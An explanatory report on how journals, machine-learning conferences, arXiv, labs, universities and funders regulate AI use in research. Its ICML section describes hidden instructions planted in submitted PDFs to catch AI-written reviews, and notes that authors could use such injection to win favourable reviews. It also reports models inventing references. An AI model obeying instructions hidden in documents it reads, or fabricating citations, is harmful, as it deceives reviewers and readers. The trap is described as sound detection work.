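There are good replies to this where AI has affected the research itself. Staiman replied to readers that even a good reviewer would miss some manipulated or mistaken results. In a post for the publisher JMIR, *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, Leung (2026) advised authors to describe AI tools in the methods section as rigorously as any other instrument. If readers know that a model sorted a study's interview transcripts into categories, they can ask how often it made mistakes, or repeat the step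 with another model.

None of this applies to correcting grammar. Readers who learn that a chatbot corrected an author's English can do little with the information except think less of the author. This would most hurt people writing in a second language, who also have the most to gain from such help. The case for exempting light editing is therefore strong, but the exemption needs a boundary. Glynn wanted publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because the term has no boundary, and any author who wants to hide heavier use can claim to have done only light editing.

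### Towards one standard

In September 2025, STM, an association of academic publishers, tried to supply a common vocabulary for describing AI use. Its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) sorts the ways authors use AI but leaves each publisher to decide which uses to allow and which ones authors must declare, so publishers could use the same terms and still have different rules.

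A more ambitious project began with the World Conferences on Research Integrity, which bring together people who work on research misconduct and good practice. Kari Weaver, a librarian in Ontario, and Bert Seghers, who heads a European network of research integrity offices, lead a team drafting a global standard for disclosing AI use in research articles, provisionally called the Vancouver Standard. Its supporters include COPE, STM and the International Science Council. The first consultation ended in February 2026 and the second ran from July to October. A third, in late 2026 and early 2027, is to refine the draft.

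*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) presents the second-round proposal, which has a single threshold. Authors should disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. To decide, they should ask whether a colleague in their discipline would reasonably need to know about the use to understand the research or judge its reliability. Spellchecking, grammar correction, polishing and formatting are generally exempt, although many small uses can add up to a substantive one. Weaver and colleagues rejected a numerical threshold because nobody has an objective way to calculate how much of a result came from AI.

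The test is sensible, and it allows for differences between fields. Philosophers may consider language editing substantive while other researchers consider it routine. But to apply the test, authors must predict what their colleagues would want to know, and colleagues currently disagree. The proposal helps more with how to disclose. It divides research into 18 tasks, from generating ideas to editing the reference list, so that authors can name what AI did in standard terms and readers can compare papers. The consultation also covers whether this information belongs in the relevant parts of the article, where it has context, or in a separate statement, where it is easy to find but may make AI use look suspect.

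The most contested idea is a compulsory declaration in every paper, even when there is nothing to declare. At present, if a paper does not mention AI, readers cannot tell whether the author did not use it, used it trivially, never considered the question or decided not to disclose it. Under the proposal, authors with nothing to declare would have to state that they had not used AI in any way that met the threshold. Many respondents to the first consultation favoured this, and journals already require the equivalent for conflicts of interest. Opponents object to adding another form and to treating AI differently from other software, perhaps only for a short transitional period.

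A compulsory declaration could change behaviour even if journals could not detect AI use, because some people who are content to say nothing would hesitate to sign a false statement. Data availability statements may work partly in this way. Editors could also refuse to send a paper out for review until it included the declaration. But they would not know whether the declaration was true, and the threshold for disclosure leaves plenty of room for sincere mistakes. An author who had a chatbot rewrite every paragraph could sign in the belief that it had only polished the English.

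## AI rules at machine-learning conferences and preprint servers

Journals seldom check whether authors have declared their use of AI, but machine-learning conferences have begun to check both papers and peer reviews. In 2026 they rejected hundreds of papers for breaking AI rules. arXiv, the server where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review, now suspends authors who submit AI output they evidently did not read.

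### Thousands of papers, one deadline

In computer science a conference paper is usually the final publication, and the leading conferences carry as much prestige as good journals. The best known in machine learning are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A journal editor can spend weeks on a doubtful manuscript, but a conference receives all its submissions at one deadline. ICML 2026 had received 24,661 papers by late January and had to decide on them by the end of April. In 2023 it received 6,538, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which several of the conference's organisers co-wrote.

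Machine-learning conferences receive more papers than volunteers can review, so authors have to review too. ICML requires each submission to nominate one of its authors as a *reciprocal reviewer*. The organisers can therefore punish a reviewer by rejecting the reviewer's own paper, a penalty that journals lack. The program chairs, who write the rules, change every year, so a rule may last for only one conference.

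### Rules for authors and reviewers

ICML wrote one of the first AI rules in January 2023, the same month *Science* banned text generated by ChatGPT. ICML prohibited papers containing text generated by a language model, but let authors use a model to edit their own writing.

Conferences have since given authors more freedom. In 2025 NeurIPS welcomed "any tool that is suitable" and asked authors to describe a language model only if it was an important or unusual part of their method. Its 2026 handbook kept this rule for the main track. ICLR was stricter about disclosure and told authors in August 2025 to declare any use of a language model in papers for its 2026 conference.

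For 2027, ICLR has replaced that instruction with a compulsory section on AI use in every paper and two lists, one of uses that authors must disclose and one of uses they are only advised to disclose. Under its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, authors must disclose AI help with hypotheses, proofs, methods, translation and interpreting results. Disclosing help with drafting the paper is only recommended. An author who used a chatbot to translate an introduction from Korean would therefore apparently have to disclose it, but an author who had the chatbot write the introduction would not.

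FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, changed its rules much as *Science* did. It prohibited AI-generated text in 2026 but allows it for 2027 if authors disclose it. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explained in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that the change brings the conference closer to the policy of its parent society, the Association for Computing Machinery.

The rules for reviewers have diverged more.

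| Conference | Earlier rule for reviewers | Later rule for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| ICML | 2025: no AI | 2026: either no AI or limited help, depending on the policy assigned |
| ICLR | 2026: AI allowed if disclosed | 2027: AI allowed if disclosed, and reviewers must also file their own original text |
| NeurIPS | 2025: no AI | 2026: no AI, except an official tool on some papers |

ICML gave up its uniform ban after surveying past reviewers. Only 74 people answered the survey closest to the final policies. About 40% of them strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred permission (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). Around 40% of respondents also said they would be hampered without AI help with writing and might stop reviewing.

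The organisers therefore offered two policies. The conservative one prohibited AI. The permissive one let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to find the paper's strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy for their papers if they were willing to follow it when they reviewed. Authors insisted on it for 29% of papers. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the conservative policy, 34% preferred the permissive one, and half would accept either.

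In an experiment, NeurIPS put a chatbot inside its reviewing system and randomly assigned each paper to be reviewed with or without it. NeurIPS recorded what participating reviewers asked the chatbot.

Conferences in neighbouring fields disagree as well. ISCA's *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*, for a conference on computer architecture, forbid reviewers any AI help because submissions are confidential. QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, for a conference on quantum information, allows it with disclosure. The major conferences share the principle that people remain responsible for whatever they submit.

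### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

In November 2025 Graham Neubig, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, received peer reviews from a major AI conference that were wordy, full of bullet points, and asked for statistical analyses reviewers in his field do not normally request. He offered a reward to anyone who could scan all of the conference's reviews for AI text. Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram Labs, replied the next day (*Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, 2025).

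Pangram classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half. Heavy AI use was less common in the papers, 9% of which contained more than 50% AI text, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). A similar test classed nearly all reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, as human, so the detector probably rarely mistakes ordinary human writing for AI.

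ICLR allowed AI use with disclosure, so the 21% is not a rate of rule-breaking. The test on old reviews also cannot show how the detector treats reviews that a person wrote and a chatbot polished. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, which found that the detectors often classified such reviews as AI-written. Even if a detector wrongly flagged only 0.5% of reviews, that would have been 379 reviews at ICLR.

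ICLR (2026) ran two detectors over every review and told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a group of papers, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs treated the flag as one possible sign of a poor review. ICLR said it would remove from its pool any reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews, whether or not AI was the cause. A false alarm therefore did little harm, but a reviewer who submitted a competent AI-generated review without disclosing it also faced little risk of a penalty.

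### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

ICML's organisers wanted stronger evidence of AI use in reviews than a detector could provide. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the paper to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the form would submit the phrases too. In tests, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

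ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* bans every attempt at "prompt injection", which means planting instructions for an AI reviewer in a paper, because an author could use it to obtain a favourable review.

On 18 March 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reported that the trap had caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, for which 398 of those people were the reciprocal reviewers. The rejections also affected co-authors who had done nothing wrong. The organisers also removed the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

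The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the conservative policy. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was commenting on it. Some of the reviewers caught wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility.

The trap also flagged about 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, nearly twice the rate under the ban. ICML took no action on these reviews because the permissive policy let reviewers upload papers and have a chatbot polish their text.

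### What the trap missed

Kim and colleagues surveyed ICML's reviewers anonymously in July, excluding those already caught breaking the rules. Of 732 who had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using AI. The rate of admitted violations was higher under the permissive policy, where 36.5% of 425 respondents reported a prohibited use, such as brainstorming criticisms or drafting part of the review. Many blamed their workload or said they did not know what was allowed.

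About 11,000 reviewers were under the ban, and the trap caught fewer than 5% of them. If 22.5% of the rest also broke the rule, the trap caught roughly one violator in six. The true share is probably lower, because people who broke the rule had less reason to answer a survey about it. The trap was public for almost the whole review period, and anyone who knew about it could avoid it by rewording the chatbot's answer.

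The conference also ran a randomised test of whether its rule changed behaviour, which is rare for research rules. Among reviewers who would accept either policy, the organisers randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. Pangram then classed 48% of a sample of reviews written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. The ban therefore reduced AI use, though about half of the reviews written under it still appeared to contain AI text. Among reviewers who did not use AI, 62% gave the policy as a reason.

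The ban had almost no effect on the acceptance rate. The organisers moved 1,686 randomly chosen papers from the permissive policy to the ban, and 27.0% of them were accepted, against 26.5% of the papers that stayed. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. Since many reviewers ignored the ban and some under the permissive policy did not use AI, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of AI on scores. It also could not test whether the ban achieved its other purpose, which was to respect authors who did not want a chatbot reading their unpublished work.

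### Proof of human writing at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. In 2026 its chairs required authors to write these papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, and to declare how they had used it. NeurIPS then ran all of the nearly 1,000 submissions through Pangram, an AI-text detector.

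The detector divides a paper into passages and calculates the percentage that it classes as AI-generated. The chairs combined this percentage with other evidence.

| Score | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone with at least one scoring this high | Rejected | 79 |
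| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or declared nothing | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors could prove compliance | 123 |

The 178 papers in the first three rows had no ordinary right of appeal. Authors could appeal the other 123 until 15 June by providing a version history showing the paper before and after AI editing, and an analysis showing that the AI had added no substantive content. An author who had written honestly but kept no drafts would find this hard, though the chairs were willing to consider other evidence.

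The chairs tested the detector before acting on it. None of 159 papers from FAccT 2022, written before ChatGPT, scored 50% or more. Zero errors in 159 papers is still compatible with a false-positive rate of almost 2%, or up to 18 papers at NeurIPS. Audits by Pangram and outsiders put the rate below 0.1%, or about one paper. The chairs also tried 12 uses of AI on ten passages, and the detector never flagged the permitted uses. Ten passages are too few to support strong conclusions about authors whose English differs from that of typical conference papers.

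### References to papers that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references, and authors who do not check them submit papers that contain them. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper published in 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language processing. Nearly 300 contained at least one invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. EMNLP accepted more than 100 of them into its main programme or companion volume, so its reviewers missed the problem.

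*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found fewer invented references in computing education research, but the number in the proceedings of the field's main symposium rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The count was conservative, since it included only references that the investigators could prove false, such as a real title attributed to people who had not written the paper.

Invented references are much better evidence than a detector's score because anyone can check whether a cited work exists. ICLR 2026 used software to compare references with bibliographic databases, but the software also flagged real works, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs and then the program chairs checked the flagged references, so at least three people looked at each suspect paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and allowed appeals. These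 were among the 779 papers, 4% of submissions, that it rejected without review for breaking rules of any kind.

### arXiv's one-year suspension

arXiv does not review papers, though moderators check that submissions belong there. Its computer science section restricted review articles and position papers in late 2025, and in January 2026 the server tightened its checks on first-time contributors, as Particle.news reports. Newcomers need an endorsement from an established author, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

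In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for papers containing "incontrovertible evidence" that their authors did not check what a language model wrote. 404 Media quotes his examples, which include invented references and leftover chatbot text offering to make further changes. Authors lose access to arXiv for a year. After that, according to Research Information, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will post them. This requirement may hurt more than the suspension, because researchers use arXiv to publish before peer review.

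A moderator must document the problem and the section chair must confirm it, and authors can appeal. Like ICLR's check on references, the rule punishes carelessness and leaves authors free to use AI. In July, CERN Courier (2026) quoted arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, describing the same high threshold. Research integrity specialists welcomed the penalty but doubted arXiv could enforce it across so many submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

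The Next Web called the penalty the first of its kind at a major preprint platform, and there is little sign yet that other servers have copied it. PREreview, where researchers publish reviews of preprints, took a different approach. Its staff had noticed reviews that seemed AI-written but carried no disclosure, and people who declared their AI use properly but published several reviews very quickly. Sansing (2026) explained in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that PREreview wants to make AI use visible without being punitive. A volunteer platform that needs reviewers has less power to punish them than a server that almost everyone in a field uses.

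### Whether behaviour changed

ICLR announced in November 2025 that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. There is no sign in the following spring's NeurIPS submissions that this deterred authors elsewhere. In the position-paper track, the share of papers in which the AI detector Pangram classed every passage as AI-generated rose from 8% in 2025 to 28% in 2026, despite the track's new rule on AI use. In the evaluations and datasets track, which had no such rule, the share of papers scoring at least 90% on Pangram rose from 0.8% to 9.3%.

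This is weak evidence about the rejections at NeurIPS itself, because the chairs made them after the authors had submitted. The 2027 conference will be a better test if its chairs keep the rule.

Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist, put the number of submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, compared with 19,525 valid ones the year before. Submissions grew even though the organisers had limited each author to 20 papers and allowed authors to submit only one paper on which nobody is qualified to review. ICLR explained that about a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review, and that it had rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate.

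More submissions do not mean more rule-breaking, and the number of submissions might have been higher without the limits. The organisers acknowledged that the limits also create a new way to cheat, since a newcomer can add a co-author who is an experienced researcher but did none of the work.

There is no good evidence that the rules moved AI-written papers between venues. NeurIPS's comparison covered 536 position papers from 2025 and 971 from 2026, and some of the increase could have come from authors whose papers arXiv no longer accepted. But submissions to ICLR grew faster over a similar period, so general growth is enough to explain the increase.

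Authors could easily move, however, because those penalised at ICML lost their chance only at that conference and could send the same paper to the next one within months. NeurIPS may tell its sister conferences who has plagiarised or colluded, but ICML announced nothing similar for reviewers who broke its AI rules. Conferences could coordinate more closely than journals have, since a few conferences dominate the field and share many reviewers.

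### Objections and the organisers' replies

At conferences, as at journals, rules on AI text may most disadvantage people who write in a second language. ICML responded by allowing reviewers under its permissive policy to polish their text with AI. Its organisers admitted that once polishing is allowed, a detector can no longer show that somebody broke the rule.

ICLR's 2027 rule for reviewers may make it easier to tell AI-written reviews from AI-polished ones. The *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* asks that anyone who uses AI also submit the assessment they first wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. The organisers can compare this original with the final review. Reviewers could have a chatbot write the original too, but they have no legitimate reason to do so, since authors never see it and its English doesn't need polishing. AI text detected in the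 original would therefore be stronger evidence of a violation than AI text detected in the final review.

Another objection is that the organisers are policing the wrong thing. *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, written by an ICML reviewer, argues that conferences should remove people who repeatedly review badly, with or without AI. Many respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey agreed that reviewers should be accountable for the reviews they sign, and one wrote that unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Others wanted a complete ban because they expected any permitted use to expand. ICML's organisers had already addressed the first complaint, writing that they acted because reviewers broke an agreement and that they had not judged the quality of the reviews. That is a fair defence of punishing the 506 reviewers, who had all accepted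 the conservative policy, but it does not show that the agreement improved reviewing.

The rules also go out of date quickly. ICML dropped its ban after 2025, and FAccT did the same after 2026. Survey respondents called ICML's trap "already obsolete", since newer models and alert reviewers could avoid it. The organisers mostly accept this and describe their policies as experiments. But people have trouble following rules that keep changing. Two months after reviewing ended, 10% of the reviewers surveyed could not say which ICML policy had applied to them.

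Conferences have made AI feedback on papers routine for authors. In 2026, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR each offered authors free feedback from a Google tool. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that 31% of responding ICML authors with experimental results ran new experiments because of it. ICML thus let authors ask an AI to find weaknesses in their papers but did not let reviewers of those papers do the same.

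The case for keeping AI out of reviewers' judgements also depends on people judging papers better than AI does. In October 2026, Gary King, who had called for replication rules in political science three decades earlier, and a colleague argued that people no longer do. Their paper, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), found AI reviews better on every measure than well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. Other comparisons are mixed. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at one medical journal, while two editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews on most criteria.

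Another large conference, AAAI, has already added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers. In the ICML survey, 54% of respondents supported some kind of trial of such reviews and 30% opposed any use of them. ICLR's chairs wrote that people should keep deciding which results are understandable and important, because research ultimately serves human understanding. That argument does not depend on whether people or AI review better.

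## University, research-group and funder rules on AI

Journals and conferences mostly deal with a researcher once the paper is finished. By then she may have spent two years asking a chatbot to write her code and interpret her results. Her supervisor, university and funder can set rules while she is still doing the work.

### What group leaders tell their members

The most local rules come from the head of a research group, usually called the principal investigator. No survey seems to have counted how many groups have written rules. Blekhman (2026), in *You need to make AI guidelines for your lab*, thought that most investigators had not yet seriously considered how their labs should use AI. Some departments let them set the rules. In the University of Maryland's psychology department (2026), for example, each supervisor can write a lab policy guided by the university's rules. The published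 examples come from people who care enough about AI to post a policy online, so they are better evidence of how much the rules vary than of how common they are.

An early example is the *Large Language Model (LLM) and Generative AI Use Policy* (2025) of Yale's Human Nature Lab. Members may use AI to write and debug code if they personally review every line, but they may not use it to write or edit manuscripts, and they may not upload the lab's data, which are often confidential. The lab worried that a model might invent facts or plagiarise, and that a draft uploaded for editing could leak to rivals using the same model.

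The lab also wrongly believed that most journals made authors certify that they had not used a language model for writing. He and Bu's figures for the same month show that very few leading journals prohibited AI writing and most asked for disclosure. The lab's rule was stricter than those of most journals it was trying to satisfy.

Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford, published his lab's rules in October 2026 in *My lab's AI policies and norms*, a post on his blog Babies Learning Language. He bans AI-written text in papers and wants every paper to include an AI disclosure, even if the authors used no AI. But he requires an AI model to review each paper before his lab submits it. He had been embarrassed by how many errors the models caught in papers he had already read several times.

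| Group | AI-written text in papers | AI comments or edits on a draft | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Nature Lab, Yale | Banned | Editing banned | Allowed if the researcher reviews every line |
| Frank, Stanford | Banned | AI review compulsory before submission | Encouraged, with tests and version control |
| Gureckis, New York University | Allowed if every factual claim has a primary source | Encouraged for grammar and clarity | Allowed, with compulsory tests for analyses |
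| Schuck, Hamburg | Researchers should write their own version first | Encouraged | Allowed for simple tasks; researchers should know how to program |

Before every submission, a postdoc who moved from the Yale lab to the Stanford lab would have to do something the Yale lab would probably have forbidden.

*Lab AI Policy* (Gureckis, 2026) sets unusually specific tests. If AI helped write a statistical analysis, the researcher must first run the code on simulated data with a known answer, and publish the checking script with the paper. Before submission, somebody must also confirm that every reference exists and read at least the abstract of each cited work. Gureckis prefers using a script to look up each reference over asking a chatbot whether the references seem right, because the chatbot may confirm invented ones.

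### Rules meant to protect training

Group leaders worry about whether their students are learning, a concern journals largely do not share. Blekhman explains the worry with an argument from the biologist Arjun Krishnan. Older software ran the statistical test a researcher had chosen, but a chatbot can choose the test too. An expert can catch a bad choice, but a student often can't, because checking the analysis requires the knowledge she would have gained by doing it. If the code runs and the figures look professional, an unsuitable method can go unnoticed.

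Several labs set different rules for beginners. The Ross-Ibarra Lab at the University of California, Davis, permits different uses of AI depending on experience. JRaviLab's *LLM use guidelines for research trainees* advise trainees against using AI for any kind of writing they have done alone fewer than about 10 to 20 times, or any coding task they have done fewer than about 5 to 10 times.

Those numbers look arbitrary, but some evidence supports the idea behind them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* describes two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues in which people learned to program with or without a language model. Average learning was the same. But those who had the model write solutions covered more material and understood less of it, while those who asked it for explanations understood more. This supports regulating how students use AI rather than banning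 it completely, although the experiments covered only programming.

Other groups have chosen bans anyway. A lab at the University at Buffalo has opted out of generative AI for writing, brainstorming and developing methods (*genai policy*, 2026). After a year of discussion, Colin Carlson's group agreed to ban it for writing. In The Carlson Lab's *The only reason you’ll ever need not to write with AI*, Carlson argues that authors cannot check a model's training data for passages that its output resembles, so they risk plagiarism accusations, including ones made in bad faith, that could end a career. He thinks women and people of colour face the greatest risk.

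### Whether members obey

A group leader can enforce a rule in ways that a journal cannot, because she sees drafts and hears students explain their work. In *AI Policy*, Assadi (2026) sets rules of this kind for his theoretical computer science group at Waterloo. Members must log all their prompts. Anyone who presents an idea that came from AI must say so and be able to reproduce the whole argument without consulting the chat, a test that requires no AI detector. Until they can do this, the group treats the idea as unverified, even if software has checked the proof.

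No one has published a measurement of compliance with any of these policies. *AI and the PI*, an article on laboratory work, describes blanket bans as impractical to enforce. The Dutton Lab (2026) at the University of Florida requires members to acknowledge its policy when they join and every year afterwards, which shows only that they have seen it. Assadi reserves the right to scrap his whole policy and allow unrestricted AI use.

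Some guidance may still help students. *Artificial Intelligence in Graduate Education* (2026), a report by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, quotes a dean describing a survey at one university. About 60% of graduate students whose teachers gave no guidance on AI were afraid of using it, mostly because they feared judgement or accusations of dishonesty, compared with about 30% of those with some guidance. Students who talk easily with their teachers may be less anxious anyway, so the guidance may not explain the whole difference.

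### How many universities have a research policy

Universities wrote their first AI rules mainly for students' essays and exams. The fullest evidence on rules for research is Uttley's (2026) *Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use*, a report for the UK Committee on Research Integrity. It covers the guidance that 44 universities and 23 national bodies, such as funders and learned societies, had made public by September 2025.

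| What the 44 universities provided | Universities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance focused on education and student assessment | 27 | 61% |
| Policy or guidance specific to research | 12 | 27% |
| Detailed guidance that helps researchers develop skills | 6 | 14% |
| A position statement, strategy, policy and detailed guidance together | 1 | 2% |

Eighteen of the national bodies (78%) had published a strategy, policy or discussion paper on AI in research. Uttley could not see documents behind staff logins, so some universities may have had rules that she did not count. Other universities would find it hard to copy those rules, though, because they could not read them either.

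Adoption looks higher in the United States, though the surveys asked different questions. NORC surveyed the deans of 299 graduate schools in spring 2025, and 159 replied. Of their schools, 44% had an AI policy or guidelines, 29% were writing one, and 27% had not started. About 80% of the existing policies covered graduate students' use of AI in research. Fourteen schools had no plans for a policy, and nine of these preferred to let faculty or departments decide.

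According to Times Higher Education's *Two-thirds of universities report AI use among doctoral students* (2026), 38% of the 217 universities surveyed by the European University Association were writing their first AI policies. Almost a quarter did not know how much their doctoral candidates were using AI, so they could not know whether candidates were following any rules they had. Blekhman cites a *Nature* editorial reporting that only 5% of European universities in one survey thought their AI guidelines for doctoral education were sufficient.

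Uttley found that the British texts agreed that researchers remain responsible for their work, that AI cannot be an author, that nobody should use it in confidential peer review, and that researchers should declare substantial use. The texts disagreed about what "substantial" means. Some limited it to interpretation and analysis, while others included everything beyond basic proofreading. Some universities wanted researchers to declare the tools, prompts and outputs, while others accepted a brief acknowledgement.

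Many of the universities also banned AI-detection software because they considered it unreliable and unfair to people writing in a second language. These universities would mostly have to rely on a conversation with the researcher, whereas NeurIPS used such software to reject papers.

### What happens to a rule-breaker at Arizona

The University of Arizona passes on guidance from the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in research that the Public Health Service funds. ORI recommends that researchers identify any generative AI tools they used in the research, the manuscript and the grant application, and explain how they used them.

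Suppose a doctoral student at Arizona has a chatbot sort 200 interview transcripts into categories, and her paper reports that two people did it. Under the university's guidance, that inaccurate description may be evidence of falsification, which federal rules treat as research misconduct along with fabrication and plagiarism. Describing the chatbot's role honestly would give her a better defence, but Arizona warns that disclosure is not a "safe harbor". A disclosed use can still count as evidence of misconduct if it departs from accepted practice in her field. She could also get into trouble without using a chatbot, since some phone cameras automatically alter images.

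The ORI recommendation on disclosure is not itself binding, but the misconduct rules are. Universities that receive Public Health Service money must file an assurance that they will investigate allegations of misconduct. A university that finds misconduct can discipline or dismiss the researcher, and ORI can seek to bar the researcher from federal funding for several years. Investigators must show that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so an honest mistake is not misconduct.

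The case would therefore depend partly on what other researchers in the student's field accept, and so could a federal penalty. In many fields, researchers have not yet agreed on what is acceptable. Gureckis, for example, thinks that researchers should not normally use a language model as their main method of analysis, such as when they classify open-ended answers, but another psychologist might find that use routine.

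### What funders forbid

Since June 2023 NIH has prohibited peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques, mainly to protect confidentiality. A reviewer who pastes an application into a commercial chatbot sends someone's unpublished ideas to a company. The University of Rochester (2024) tells its researchers that both NIH and the National Science Foundation treat such use as a breach of confidentiality. NIH can remove a reviewer who breaks confidentiality and inform the reviewer's employer.

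NIH added rules for applicants in July 2025. It will not consider an application, or a section of one, to be the applicant's original idea if AI "substantially developed" it. If NIH discovers the AI use after making the award, it can refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, withhold future awards or end the grant. It also limited each principal investigator to six applications a year because some had begun to submit very large numbers, in one case more than 40 in a single round.

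NIH can enforce its limit of six applications much more easily than its rule against proposals "substantially" developed by AI. Nobody can say exactly when AI's contribution becomes substantial, and detectors cannot distinguish an AI idea written up by a person from the person's own idea. NIH only has to count applications to enforce the limit. The limit restrains people who use AI to produce applications in bulk without requiring anyone to prove that they used it. Like ICLR's limit on papers, it also restricts prolific researchers who write every word themselves.

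UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, also forbids its reviewers and panel members to use generative AI in assessment, under a policy of September 2024. Applicants may use AI to prepare proposals if they do so responsibly. *Ten simple rules for optimal and careful use of generative AI* lists Canada's three federal research agencies and the European Research Council among other funders that have restricted AI in grant review.

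These bans are binding, but some reviewers probably ignore them. In a survey of reviewers under ICML's ban, more than a fifth admitted ignoring it. Grant reviewers may be more careful with confidential proposals, but there seems to be no published count of violations.

Funders also ask about AI use less often than journals do. In the Oxford University Press survey, 61% of 535 recent grant applicants said the application did not ask them to declare AI use, according to Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026). Among 1,119 recent journal authors, 40% had not been asked.

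The European Commission developed its living guidelines with governments and research organisations because so many bodies were issuing their own AI guidance. Under the guidelines, which reached their fourth version in October 2026, researchers should consider whether AI is the right tool for the task, remain accountable for the results, protect confidentiality and disclose their use of AI. The guidelines also include recommendations for universities and funders.

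The guidelines carry no penalty, and their drafters say the recommendations translate existing expectations rather than add new requirements. Someone who ignores the advice on confidentiality may still break data-protection law or a contract. The guidelines could become binding only if a university or funder wrote them into its own rules. The drafters encourage institutions to adapt the text, which would help it spread but also allow different versions to develop.

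### Who copies whom

Many of the group leaders name their sources, so some of the copying can be traced. Gureckis drafted his policy after a meeting at his university and included a table of the AI rules at machine-learning and cognitive science conferences. He said his lab would match or exceed those rules, and he plans to review the policy especially when major journals or conferences change theirs. Assadi's group follows the rules of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. Both are copying conferences whose rules their students have to satisfy anyway.

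Labs also copy one another. Schuck's *Lab Policy on the Use of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Gureckis and Frank, among others, and repeats almost word for word Gureckis's instruction on checking references. The Dutton Lab cites its own university and Northeastern University's standards. The Levenstein Lab's *Generative AI Use* lists the European guidelines first among its resources, though the lab is not obliged to follow them.

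Universities also borrow AI guidance from elsewhere. Rochester's guidelines link to Cornell's and Wisconsin's, and Arizona passes on guidance from a federal office. A reader of the Times Higher Education article complained that universities usually wait for somebody else to write guidelines and then paste them into their own procedures. In a NORC survey, 65% of deans said industry and the labour market strongly motivated their school to bring AI into its policies and practices, while 39% named funders' requirements and 30% named competition from similar institutions. These figures are an imperfect measure of why schools adopt AI rules, because the question also covered using AI and deans may not like to admit that they copied a rival.

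The copying has produced agreement on principles, but even labs that cite one another disagree about using AI to write. Schuck credits both Gureckis, who allows AI prose, and Frank, who has since banned it from papers. The links are mostly within neighbouring parts of psychology and neuroscience, so they show how a norm might spread in one discipline, through people who read one another's blogs and hire one another's students.

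Some researchers think a field should not have a single rule. Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues (2026), in *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, describe four imaginary types of astronomy group. One wants results quickly, another wants to train scientists, a third cares most about reliable methods and a fourth looks after data. The first group might reasonably let AI write routine code that the second makes its students write. The authors disagree among themselves about where the limits should be. They include one group's policy as an example, but advise other groups to write their own using a blank worksheet.

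This is a good argument against a common rule on who writes the code. It is weaker against common rules on disclosure or confidential data, where one group's choice affects people outside it. The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs* describes a lab that wrote its own policy, then calls for a statement by neuroscientists as a whole, like the Leiden Declaration on AI that mathematicians have issued. It warns that whatever researchers quietly start doing will otherwise become the norm.

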